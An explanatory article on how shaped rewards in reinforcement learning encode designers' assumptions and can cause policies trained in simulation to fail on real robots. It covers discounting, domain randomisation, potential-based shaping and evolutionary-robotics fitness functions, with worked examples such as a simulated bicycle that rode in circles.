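# How shaped rewards encode expert behaviour, and why policies trained on them in simulation can fail in the real world

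## Rewards, shaping and training in simulation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. The system learns only from the reward and is never shown the correct action, so the designer has to convey almost everything about the task through the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward.

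Engineers often use that formula to specify more than the task. A walking robot may receive reward for reaching the far side of a room, and also for keeping its body level and lifting its feet to a set height. The extra reward usually speeds up training, which sometimes fails without it. But it can also produce a policy that performs well in the simulator where it was trained and badly on a real floor.

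### Reward and return

Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run. Most algorithms discount rewards that come later. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1,

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Details such as the discount factor γ decide which behaviour counts as best. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the return; if γ is 0.99, it adds about 0.91. A robot in a maze might get a reward of 1 for getting out and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, every way out has a return of 1, so a robot that wanders for an hour scores as well as one that walks straight to the exit. Discounting makes the quick route better, and so does a reward of −1 for every step spent inside.

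The reward for escaping is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely, in this case only on success. Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. If escape takes 20 correct choices in a row among four directions each, a random policy gets out about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, every attempt returns zero, however close it came. Even after a success, it is unclear which earlier actions deserve the credit. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that much of the value of a drive comes at its end, when the car arrives or fails to, minutes or hours after the decisions that mattered.

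A dense reward arrives at almost every step, but it is not necessarily informative. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid in which the goal square earns +10 and every other square −1. Until the system first reaches the goal by chance, it receives the same reward on every square. A reward based on something like distance provides more guidance. For example, a robot arm can score more as it nears the object it should pick up.

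A reward based on distance to the goal assumes that nearer is better. That is sound for a robot arm moving over an empty table, but it can be badly wrong in a maze, where a dead end may lie right beside the exit. A robot that earns reward at every step for being close to the exit could settle in that dead end. Such a belief about how to do the task becomes encoded behaviour once it is part of the reward, and the designer may add it without noticing.

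### Practice without a robot

Physical practice is slow and breaks things. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that researchers needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect roughly 130,000 demonstrations for the robot-control model RT-1. People had arranged those examples of the task. A policy that starts from random actions usually needs far more attempts, many of which fail.

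Engineers train robots in simulators, programs that compute how a robot and its surroundings would move. A simulated fall damages nothing, an experiment can restart from the same position, and the simulation can run faster than real time. Around 2021, the simulator Isaac Gym moved both the physics and the learning onto a single graphics processor, which made training a hundred to a thousand times faster than on conventional processors. In a 2022 result cited by He and Xu, Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policies worked on the physical robot. Training in simulation often succeeds, so its failures need a more specific explanation than that simulators are unreal.

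*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many ways in which simulators are inexact. Most treat a robot's limbs as rigid, though real ones bend and vibrate. Simulated motors deliver the commanded force at once, while real motors lag. Few simulators model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real robot has less strength than the simulated one when it accelerates hardest. A policy can come to depend on such errors, because training favours whatever scores well, including movements that are possible only in the simulator.

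The result is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the real world. Older robotics papers call it the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues use that older name more narrowly, for the mismatch between the two environments themselves: given the same state and the same action, how far do the simulator's predictions of the next state stray from what really happens, and how far do its sensor readings stray from real ones? They keep this apart from the performance gap, which is the difference in a policy's expected return between the two. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap for a policy π as

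G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π)

where ψ can be any measure of performance, provided that researchers apply it identically on both sides. That condition sounds like a formality, but with shaped rewards it is easy to violate.

No simulator can match the real world perfectly, but Aljalbout and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, as long as the policy tolerates the differences. Domain randomisation is the most popular way to get that tolerance. It trains the policy in many simulated worlds with different settings, so that the policy cannot rely on any single value. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. He and Xu trace visual randomisation to 2017 work by Tobin and colleagues, in which an object detector trained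 only on synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues trained a policy in simulation while varying mass, friction, damping and delay, and a physical robot used it to push objects without further training.

Domain randomisation varies the settings inside one physics engine but leaves the engine's assumptions alone, as *World Models* (2026) observes. If the engine treats every body as rigid, no choice of settings will produce a soft one. He and Xu report that Tan and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in 2018, when randomising the dynamics alone did not get their four-legged robot walking outside the simulator. They had to improve the model of its motors first and then randomise only what remained uncertain. Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can destabilise training, so engineers cannot just randomise every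 setting over a very wide range. Domain randomisation also usually leaves the reward function unchanged, so a robot rewarded for a particular way of walking is rewarded for it in every randomised world.

Simulators also provide information that a real robot's sensors measure badly or not at all, such as the exact friction under each foot, the precise position of an object, and whether two parts have touched. Roboticists call this privileged information, and it is useful during training but causes trouble later. In one common scheme, engineers first train a "teacher" policy that has access to the exact shape of the terrain. They then train a "student" to reproduce the teacher's actions from the readings that the real robot will have, so the student doesn't need privileged information outside the simulator. Lee and colleagues used this scheme in 2020 to get ANYmal across varied terrain without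 any training in the real world.

### Outcomes and methods

The standard textbooks advise designers to keep their beliefs about how to do a task out of the reward. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designer scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, the best policy is to pick up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and pick it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each time step removes this incentive, because the score then depends on the state of the floor. Russell and Norvig recommend scoring what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto give nearly the same advice in the standard text on reinforcement learning, and Knox and colleagues state it as a rule: "specify how to measure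 outcomes, not how to achieve them". Designers can put their knowledge of how to do the task into the initial policy or the initial estimates of how promising each state is, where experience can correct it.

The vacuum cleaner also shows how easy it is to break the rule by accident, because the amount of dirt collected measures activity but sounds like a result. Collecting more dirt normally goes along with a clean floor, but this stops being true as soon as a system optimises hard for collecting dirt.

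Terms in a reward function can measure what the system achieved (outcome terms) or how it acted (behaviour terms). The true reward measures only the outcome the designer wants. Anything the designer adds to guide learning is a shaping reward, and the two together make the shaped reward. Knox and colleagues concede that true and shaping rewards can be hard to tell apart when nobody has written down the true objective. For instance, a smooth ride may be a means of keeping a car under control, or it may be part of what the passenger is paying for.

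Engineers often break the rule of rewarding only the outcome, mostly because a robot may learn nothing when they follow it. A robot that is rewarded only for crossing the room, and never crosses it during training, doesn't improve. Adding a bonus for staying upright therefore seems sensible.

Another, better reason to include behaviour terms in a reward is that real motors cannot follow jerky commands. A simulated motor follows them perfectly, so nothing in the simulation discourages them unless the reward does. Aljalbout and colleagues describe it as common practice to penalise large actions and abrupt changes from one action to the next, and some engineers also penalise speed, acceleration or wasted power. A strict reading of the textbooks would exclude these penalties, but they add knowledge about the real machine that the simulator lacks, which can narrow the sim-to-real gap. The reward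 may not be the best place for this knowledge, though. Aljalbout and colleagues cite work by Mysore and colleagues on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, in which building a smoothness requirement directly into the training algorithm worked clearly better than expressing it through rewards. They also cite a similar result by Chen and colleagues for walking humanoids.

Reward shaping can change which policy is best. Only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, although Ibrahim and colleagues define reward shaping in general as having this property. An ordinary bonus for keeping the body upright carries no such guarantee. Knox and colleagues describe how this can mislead a designer, who adds a shaping reward, sees the system learn faster, and concludes that the change helped. The new reward ranks policies differently from the old one, so its top-ranked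 policy may be worse at the task than the previous best, and the faster learning curve doesn't reveal this.

### Two gaps inside one number

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels down a corridor, and its designer cares only about the share that arrive. To make training easier, the designer writes a shaped score between 0 and 1 that gives one third of the weight to delivery and two thirds to keeping the body level. After training, the simulated robot keeps its body perfectly level and delivers 70 per cent of the parcels, so its shaped score is (0.70 + 2 × 1.00) / 3 = 0.90. In a real corridor, it delivers 40 per cent of the parcels.

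Someone who sees only the 0.90 and the 0.40 will probably blame the simulator for the whole loss of 0.50. The loss has two parts:

0.90 − 0.40 = (0.90 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.20 + 0.30

The 0.20 is the shaped score minus the task score, both in simulation, and can be called the shaping gap. It existed before the robot was used in the real world, and more accurate physics would not have removed it. The 0.30 is the task score in simulation minus the task score in reality. This is the sim-to-real gap as Da and colleagues define it, with parcels delivered as the measure in both settings.

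Shaped rewards come in arbitrary units, so the shaping gap is meaningful only after the designer has put both scores on one scale. The gap can also be negative, for example when the shaped score includes penalties that a successful robot cannot avoid. A small gap does not prove that a policy is good. A robot that never moves has a sim-to-real gap of exactly zero, because it delivers nothing in simulation or in the real corridor. It therefore satisfies the objective that Aljalbout and colleagues give for the whole field, which is to minimise the performance gap. The real score matters at least as much as the gap, and by that measure a shaped policy that completes 40 per cent of its deliveries is better than an unshaped one that never finds the door.

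The split also doesn't show that the reward caused the 0.20 and the simulator caused the 0.30, because behaviour encoded in the reward can contribute to both.

### How encoded behaviour leads to failure

In the simplest case, the robot gives up part of its task to get more shaping reward. Suppose that three parcels in ten are heavy, and that carrying a heavy one would tilt the robot's body for most of the trip. Delivery is worth one third of a point and a level body two thirds, so a tilt that lasts for more than half the trip loses more reward than the delivery adds. The robot gets more reward by leaving the heavy parcels behind, which is how it came to deliver 70 per cent with a perfectly level body. Knox and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A level body normally accompanies good carrying, but strong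 optimisation finds the cases where it does not. They also note that trading one real outcome for another, such as a little fuel for a little time, can raise the overall value of what the system does, whereas trading a real outcome for a shaping reward only looks like a gain. Failures of this kind show up in simulation if someone measures the task score there.

The guidance in a shaped reward can also suit the simulator but not the real world. Keeping the body level does no harm when a robot carries light parcels across a flat simulated floor. A real corridor may have a ramp or a raised door sill, where the robot has to pitch forward to get its feet over. Staying level then makes it stumble, and engineers could not have seen this in the simulated scores because the simulated corridor had no sills. Da and colleagues think this risk is general, because researchers tend to develop rewards on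 whatever simulator they have at hand instead of measuring the real world, and so leave real situations uncovered. Engineers usually add to the risk by designing rewards through trial and error, changing the reward repeatedly until the trained policy looks satisfactory. Knox and colleagues warn that this process can overfit, producing a reward that works in the setting where the engineers kept testing it but has unknown effects in any other. Domain randomisation offers some protection if the engineers include sills, but the reward still favours whichever way of crossing them keeps the body most level.

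Another problem arises when the shaped reward depends on privileged information. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewarding DINO* that dense rewards for robot manipulation usually require knowing the exact state of the scene, which only a simulator provides. This need not matter at first, since most policies do not use the reward when they act. But if the robot performs poorly in the corridor and its engineers want it to keep learning there, they cannot compute the reward it would learn from. Nor can they compute its shaped score to compare with the 0.90 from the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of rewards that depend on exact collisions, and add that the problem is worse for controllers that plan with a model and need the reward while they operate.

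There are ways around this, but they have their own drawbacks. One is to learn a reward from recordings of experts doing the task, but this also encodes the experts' behaviour. Krack and colleagues object that such a reward favours the particular solution in the recordings and is undefined in situations the experts never encountered. Their own system estimates the simulator's reward from two camera images and a description of the goal. On data from 24 simulated tasks, it correctly ordered more than 80 per cent of pairs of situations whose rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale. It could not identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper, the kind of event a simulator registers automatically.

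Ordinary simulator errors also cause failures in the real world. A sagging battery, a slow motor or a slippery floor would trip up even a policy trained on the true reward alone. Researchers can separate these errors from the effects of shaping by keeping the simulator fixed and changing the reward. Suppose a second parcel robot trains without the bonus for a level body and also delivers 70 per cent in simulation. If it delivers 65 per cent in the real corridor, most of the first robot's 0.30 drop traces back to the bonus. If it also falls to 40 per cent, the motors and the floor are more likely causes. Training runs vary by chance, so a serious comparison would need several robots of each sort. It would also need a second reward from which the robot can learn at all, which is often hard to find.

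A high simulated score can also reflect the designer's knowledge more than what the policy learned. About 0.67 of the parcel robot's 0.90 came from keeping its body level, which the designer had decided on before training began. The training algorithm found a way to do this, but that is a smaller achievement than working out how to carry parcels. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts, and they illustrate the danger with the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle continues and makes the movements of plugging the nest without it. Evolution built in the assumption that the beetle still has the ball, and the behaviour looks clever only while that assumption holds.

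Russell and Norvig have no objection to designers giving an agent initial knowledge, since without any it would have to begin by acting at random. But reports of results should distinguish what the designers contributed from what the agent learned. Knox and colleagues recommend that researchers define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and report the return on each. They also note that if engineers tune the reward while watching one algorithm learn, the tuning gives that algorithm an advantage over its rivals, which accounts for part of its lead in the published results.

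## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A penalty for falling was enough to teach balance. They added a bonus for heading the right way when training it to reach the goal, and in their first experiments the bicycle rode in circles. A theorem from the following year identifies which bonuses can never cause this kind of failure.

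### From balancing to steering

In the balancing task, the learning system, or agent, received five numbers at each time step: the tilt of the bicycle, the speed and acceleration of that tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight to one side. Randløv's companion paper on the same bicycle, *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, counts nine possible combinations. The reward gave the agent very little guidance, since it was −1 for a fall and 0 at every other step. The discount factor was 0.99.

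Randløv (1998) reports in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the longest of the first 151 rides in one run covered 7 metres. Across 40 agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 kilometres. Unlike a real bicycle, the simulated one had a vertical front fork, which made the equations of motion easier to derive but the bicycle harder to ride.

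Randløv stresses that the trainer does not need to know the right action in any situation, and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. The penalty for falling fits that description, since it depends only on the outcome. It works because an untrained rider falls within seconds and so gets plenty of feedback.

A distant goal gives no such feedback. Randløv and Alstrøm put theirs 1,000 metres from the start, too far for a bicycle that topples after 7 metres to reach by luck. They used one network to balance and another to steer. The agent earned a bonus when it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode the other way. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They wrote, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

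A circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then 60 metres back. If the bonus were proportional to the distance gained, 17 laps would earn as much as riding the whole kilometre, and the bicycle could earn more by continuing to circle. The designers correctly believed that a bicycle on its way to the goal would be heading towards it, but their reward function rewarded heading towards the goal whether or not the bicycle ever arrived.

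Randløv and Alstrøm's diagnosis implies that penalizing the agent for riding away from the goal would fix the problem. They eventually solved the combined task of balancing and reaching the goal.

### Why the loop wins

A small invented example shows how circling can beat arriving. Suppose that the goal is six steps away and worth 10. Each step towards it earns a bonus of 1, each step away earns 0, and γ is 0.99. A bicycle that rides straight there collects six bonuses, and the prize on the sixth step:

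(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵) + 10γ⁵ ≈ 5.85 + 9.51 ≈ 15.4

Another bicycle rides a four-step loop, with two steps towards the goal and then two away from it. A lap pays 1 + γ = 1.99, and each lap counts γ⁴ times as much as the one before, so circling for ever pays

(1 + γ) / (1 − γ⁴) ≈ 1.99 / 0.0394 ≈ 50.5

Circling earns more than three times as much reward as reaching the goal. It is therefore the better policy under this reward, and a training algorithm that settles on it is working correctly.

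The designer could try a bigger prize. In this layout, any prize above about 47 makes reaching the goal worth more than looping, but that threshold depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is 0.999, the loop earns about 500 and the prize has to exceed 497. If γ is 0.9, the loop earns only 5.5 and the original prize of 10 is already enough. So the discount factor, which many people would regard as a technical detail, can determine whether the same bonus is harmless or ruinous. Klassen gives an example without discounting, in which every step carries a penalty of 1, a step in the right direction earns an extra 3, and the goal is worth 100. One step forward and one step back together earn 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will collect more than any finite prize.

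Another fix is to give each bonus only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moves between street panoramas and gets early rewards when it comes within 200 metres of its goal. To stop the agent from repeatedly collecting these rewards near the goal, the researchers gave them only once per panorama, and only while the agent was getting closer. This removes the endless loop, but an agent could still collect slightly more reward by taking a longer route to the goal. The reported scores count only the rewards for reaching the goal, which makes experiments with and without early rewards easier to compare.

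Penalising steps away from the goal, as Randløv and Alstrøm's diagnosis suggests, works better. A penalty of 1 for each such step reduces the loop's return from 50.5 to about 1.0. The return stays above zero because the bonuses in each lap come before the penalties, so discounting shrinks the penalties more. The remainder is small here, but it could still change which of two policies scores higher when their returns are close.

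### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that removes the remainder as well. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true reward. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. The potential can express almost any opinion about which states are promising. In *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), for instance, it rises as a car gets closer to its target speed and lane.

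The proof takes a few lines. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. The sum telescopes in this way, and after T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the first term vanishes as long as the potential stays bounded. If the run ends at the goal, the term vanishes because the designer sets Φ to 0 there. In both cases the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because s₀ is its state before its first action. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

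Klassen derives the result from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the equation for the original task into the equation for the shaped one. For any policy, not only the optimal one, the value of a state in the shaped task is its value in the original task minus Φ(s). Near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

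In the bicycle example, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, so that Φ is −6 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step towards the goal then pays 1.05. On the loop, the two steps away cost 0.95 and 0.94. The returns, rounded to two decimals, are:

| | True reward only | Bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding to the goal | 9.51 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
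| Circling for ever | 0.00 | 50.50 | 6.00 |

Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from both returns, and since Φ(s₀) is −6, each return rises by 6. Every policy receives this same 6, whether it circles, reaches the goal or stands still at the start forever. Reaching the goal therefore still beats circling by 9.51, the same margin as under the true reward.

### In what sense no other bonus is safe

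Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

If a designer doesn't know how actions lead from one state to the next, only a potential-based bonus is certain not to change which route is best. With any other form of bonus, there will be two routes from one state to the same end whose discounted bonuses add up to different totals, say 3 and 1. The designer can't rule out an environment where these are the only routes available and the true reward is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The shaped totals would then be 3 and 2, so the agent would learn to take the first route even though the second is better.

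This claim covers all possible environments, so other kinds of bonus can still be harmless in some tasks. With γ at 0.9, for example, reaching the goal was still worth more than riding the loop, even with the one-sided bonus. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in each particular task. That set is larger, but a designer has to know the task's dynamics to use it, and those are written down for a simulator but not for a real bicycle on a real road.

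Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return that follows from taking that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. The bonuses therefore put the designer's opinion into the agent's starting estimates, where textbooks recommend putting it and experience can correct it. A bonus for approaching the goal, with no matching penalty for moving away, puts that opinion into the objective, where experience can't correct it.

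A potential can still contain much expert knowledge. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true optimal value of each state, which would leave the agent almost nothing to learn. One of the 1999 experiments used a grid in which a move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Dividing the grid distance to the goal by 0.8 gave a rough estimate of the number of steps left, and the potential was the negative of that estimate. Someone who could write an accurate potential for a harder task would already have solved much of it.

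### Limited training and imperfect networks

The theorem concerns the policies that are best in the end, but training always stops before then. Suppose that in the maze with a dead end right beside the exit, the potential rises as the robot's straight-line distance to the exit falls. The robot earns bonuses on its way into the dead end and loses them on its way out. The best policy is still to leave by the proper route, but a robot that has rarely got past the first few losses may not have discovered this when training stops. Learning to ride a bicycle can also take a lot of training. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) mentions an earlier reinforcement-learning approach that needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line.

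The 1999 theorem covers whether a bonus is safe, but not whether it helps. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that Ng and colleagues, like others who worked on shaping, had shown faster learning only by experiment. Which bonuses speed learning up and which slow it down remained largely unanalysed. Laud and DeJong explained the difference using the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first one. The amount of experience their algorithm needs grows exponentially with this horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. On this view, good shaping works by shortening the horizon. A potential that misjudges the maze would preserve the optimum without shortening the horizon.

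Bonuses without any guarantee can still be very useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write shaping rewards for small grid worlds and revise them after short training runs. In one task, where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3 per cent without shaping and 97.6 per cent with the revised rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards lack the potential-based form and so carry no guarantee. They note that a bonus given once per milestone can still change which route is best, and that one given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. They therefore watched for a high shaped return combined with a low success rate, the pattern that Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle would have shown. Heuristic bonuses remain the usual practice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement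 Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes shaping as useful for driving, while acknowledging that it can change how the reward ranks behaviours.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, but the ranking is still preserved among those it can, because the shift by −Φ(s₀) applies to every policy. The search for the best of them can still go wrong. The network has to estimate values from limited data, and adding a potential changes those values. Some potentials may make them harder to fit, and a moderate error is enough to reverse a close choice between two actions.

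The proof also requires the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), to be 0, so the potential must be 0 at every possible ending, including a crash. Suppose the designer of the six-step bicycle task lets the potential rise from 0 at the start to 5 on the last step before the goal, but forgets to reset it when the bicycle falls. A bicycle that rides five steps and then falls keeps a shaping reward of 5γ⁵, or about 4.75, even though it never reached the goal.

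Many recent systems also change the potential while the agent is learning, for example by updating it as their value estimates improve. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods and stresses that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential. One difficulty comes from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that many algorithms reuse for learning. If the buffer mixes bonuses calculated from an older potential with bonuses from the current one, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma also examines what happens to the guarantee when systems rescale rewards during training or learn from their own value estimates. How fast a shaping reward can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question.

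### The best policy in the wrong environment

The theorem is about two reward functions in the same environment, so it does not guarantee that a policy will still work when the environment changes. If the best policy in a simulator relies on a mistake in the simulated physics, it will still be the best policy there after potential-based shaping.

Engineers sometimes want to change the simulator's best policy because they expect it to fail on the real machine. A penalty on jerky commands does this. A potential-based bonus could not, because Ng and colleagues proved that such bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. The penalty distorts the simulator's true reward, but it may make the policy work better on the road.

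A recent bicycle used penalties of this kind. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CycleRL*, trained a policy in simulation and put it on a physical bicycle that balances by steering alone, without the shifts of weight that Randløv and Alstrøm allowed. Their reward adds up five terms at every step:

- 1 for staying up;
- up to 3 for keeping to the commanded speed;
- up to 5 for keeping to the commanded heading;
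- a penalty for large actions;
- a penalty, with twice the weight, for changes from one action to the next.

Liu and colleagues gave the speed and heading terms more weight than survival so that the policy would not learn to stand still. They set the penalties to keep the motor commands within what the real motors could follow. They tuned the whole reward by hand, and it has no potential-based guarantee, but much of it describes the task itself, which is to follow speed and heading commands.

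A bicycle that balances by steering alone is extremely sensitive to small differences between the simulator and the real machine, especially at low speed. The researchers therefore supplemented the reward by varying the simulated bicycle's mass between 15 and 45 kilograms, the height of its centre of mass between 50 and 80 centimetres, and the grip of its tyres, and by adding noise to its sensors. The published figures do not give a clean measure of the sim-to-real gap, because Liu and colleagues report a balance success rate of 99.90 per cent as a simulation result in their abstract but as a real-world result in their introduction. They also report that the physical bicycle stayed up for more than 30 minutes, whereas no training run in the simulator lasted longer than 64 seconds.

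## Evolved robots and the knowledge in their fitness functions

Evolutionary robotics uses a simplified form of natural selection to design a robot's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Researchers in this field faced the same problem as Randløv and Alstrøm, that the score they wrote to guide training could contain much of the answer. Some ranked their scoring formulas by how much of the solution each supplied. Others used real robots to measure how far they could trust success in simulation.

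*Evolutionary robotics*, a review of the field's first two decades, describes the usual cycle. The algorithm starts with a population of random controllers, most often neural networks. Each controller runs a real or simulated robot for a while, and a formula called the fitness function turns the robot's behaviour into a number. The algorithm then makes altered copies of the controllers with high fitness and repeats the process. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) found that most experiments used between 20 and 100 controllers and ran for 20 to 300 generations.

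A fitness function plays the part of a reward function. Many of them average a score f over the N steps of a trial,

F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

which is an undiscounted return divided by the number of steps. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm can use the reward at each step to work out which actions helped, while an evolutionary algorithm normally compares only the totals.

Potential-based shaping is therefore of little use here. It adds the same constant to the total of every controller that starts from the same place, so the algorithm would pick the same parents without it. A fitness term can help evolution only by changing how controllers rank, and Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that such a term leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

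### Seven classes of fitness function

Nelson and colleagues rewrote several dozen published fitness functions in a common notation, concentrating on work with real robots. They sorted the functions into seven classes by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand. They reasoned that a robot has learned more for itself when the function specifies less.

| Class | What earns fitness | Prior knowledge |
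|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing known pairs of sensor inputs and motor outputs | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting as the designer expects a good solution to act | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then harder ones as the function changes | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Full or partial completion of the task, often combined with expected behaviour | Moderate |
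| Environmental incremental | The same measure throughout, in surroundings that get harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing better than other robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Success or failure at the whole task | Very low |

A behavioural function contains only behaviour terms, and an aggregate function contains only outcome terms. Tailored and behavioural functions were by far the most common, and Nelson and colleagues say designers arrived at them by trial and error.

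Their example of a behavioural function is for a robot that should move around without hitting things. The designer rewards it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something close, so it learns to turn when those sensors fire rather than to avoid objects as such. This works in an arena where every obstacle sets off the sensors and a turn is always enough to escape, but the robot could hit an obstacle that is too low for the sensors to detect.

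Floreano and Mondada used a well-known function of this kind in 1996 for the Khepera, a wheeled robot about six centimetres across. At each step it earned

f = mean(v_l, v_r) × (1 − √|v_l − v_r|) × (1 − s)

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels and s is the strongest reading from the infrared sensors, which rises near an object. The three factors reward speed, straight driving and distance from obstacles, but none of them measures where the robot has got to. After 50 generations on the physical robot, the best controller could travel round a maze-like course indefinitely without hitting the walls or sticking in a corner. Encoded behaviour worked well here, in the same surroundings in which it had evolved.

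There is little evidence on whether encoding more knowledge in a fitness function produces better controllers. In 2000, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues evolved box-pushing robots with four different fitness functions. The simplest, which contained the least knowledge of how to push a box, rewarded the distance the box had moved, minus half the final distance between the box and the robot. It gave the best solutions, though the researchers demonstrated only its controllers on a real robot. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the designers' ideas about good pushing may not have helped, but add that the comparison produced no statistically significant results that would apply more widely.

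Both detailed and simple fitness functions have also produced walking robots. In 1998, Gomi and Ide multiplied together terms for strides, motor current, balance and scraping the belly on the floor, much like the terms in the reward tables of today's walking robots. Their function produced efficient gaits on a real robot within 50 generations. Two years later, Earon and colleagues rewarded another real robot only for the distance it walked on a treadmill, and had working gaits after 23 generations. The robots and controllers differed, so these results do not show which function was better. Nelson and colleagues also warn that researchers rarely publish failures, so their survey can show that pure success measures sometimes work, but not how often they fail to produce any useful behaviour.

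### The bootstrap problem

An aggregate function for a robot that gathers objects might count the objects in its nest at the end of a trial. Suppose a random controller has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing back an object in a trial. A population of 100 controllers goes through 10,000 trials in 100 generations, so if the controllers stay no better than random, the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, every controller has a fitness of zero and the algorithm chooses parents at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. It is the evolutionary version of the sparse reward problem in the maze, and Nelson and colleagues say it led most researchers to dismiss aggregate functions until the 2000s.

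Most of the remedies supply the designer's knowledge in a different way. Nolfi's 1997 robot had to pick up pegs and drop them outside an arena. Its elaborate scoring procedure allowed only one overall solution to evolve, in which the robot wandered until it was near a peg, picked it up, carried it to the edge and let go. The evolved controllers did this in more than 90 per cent of attempts, both in simulation and on the real robot.

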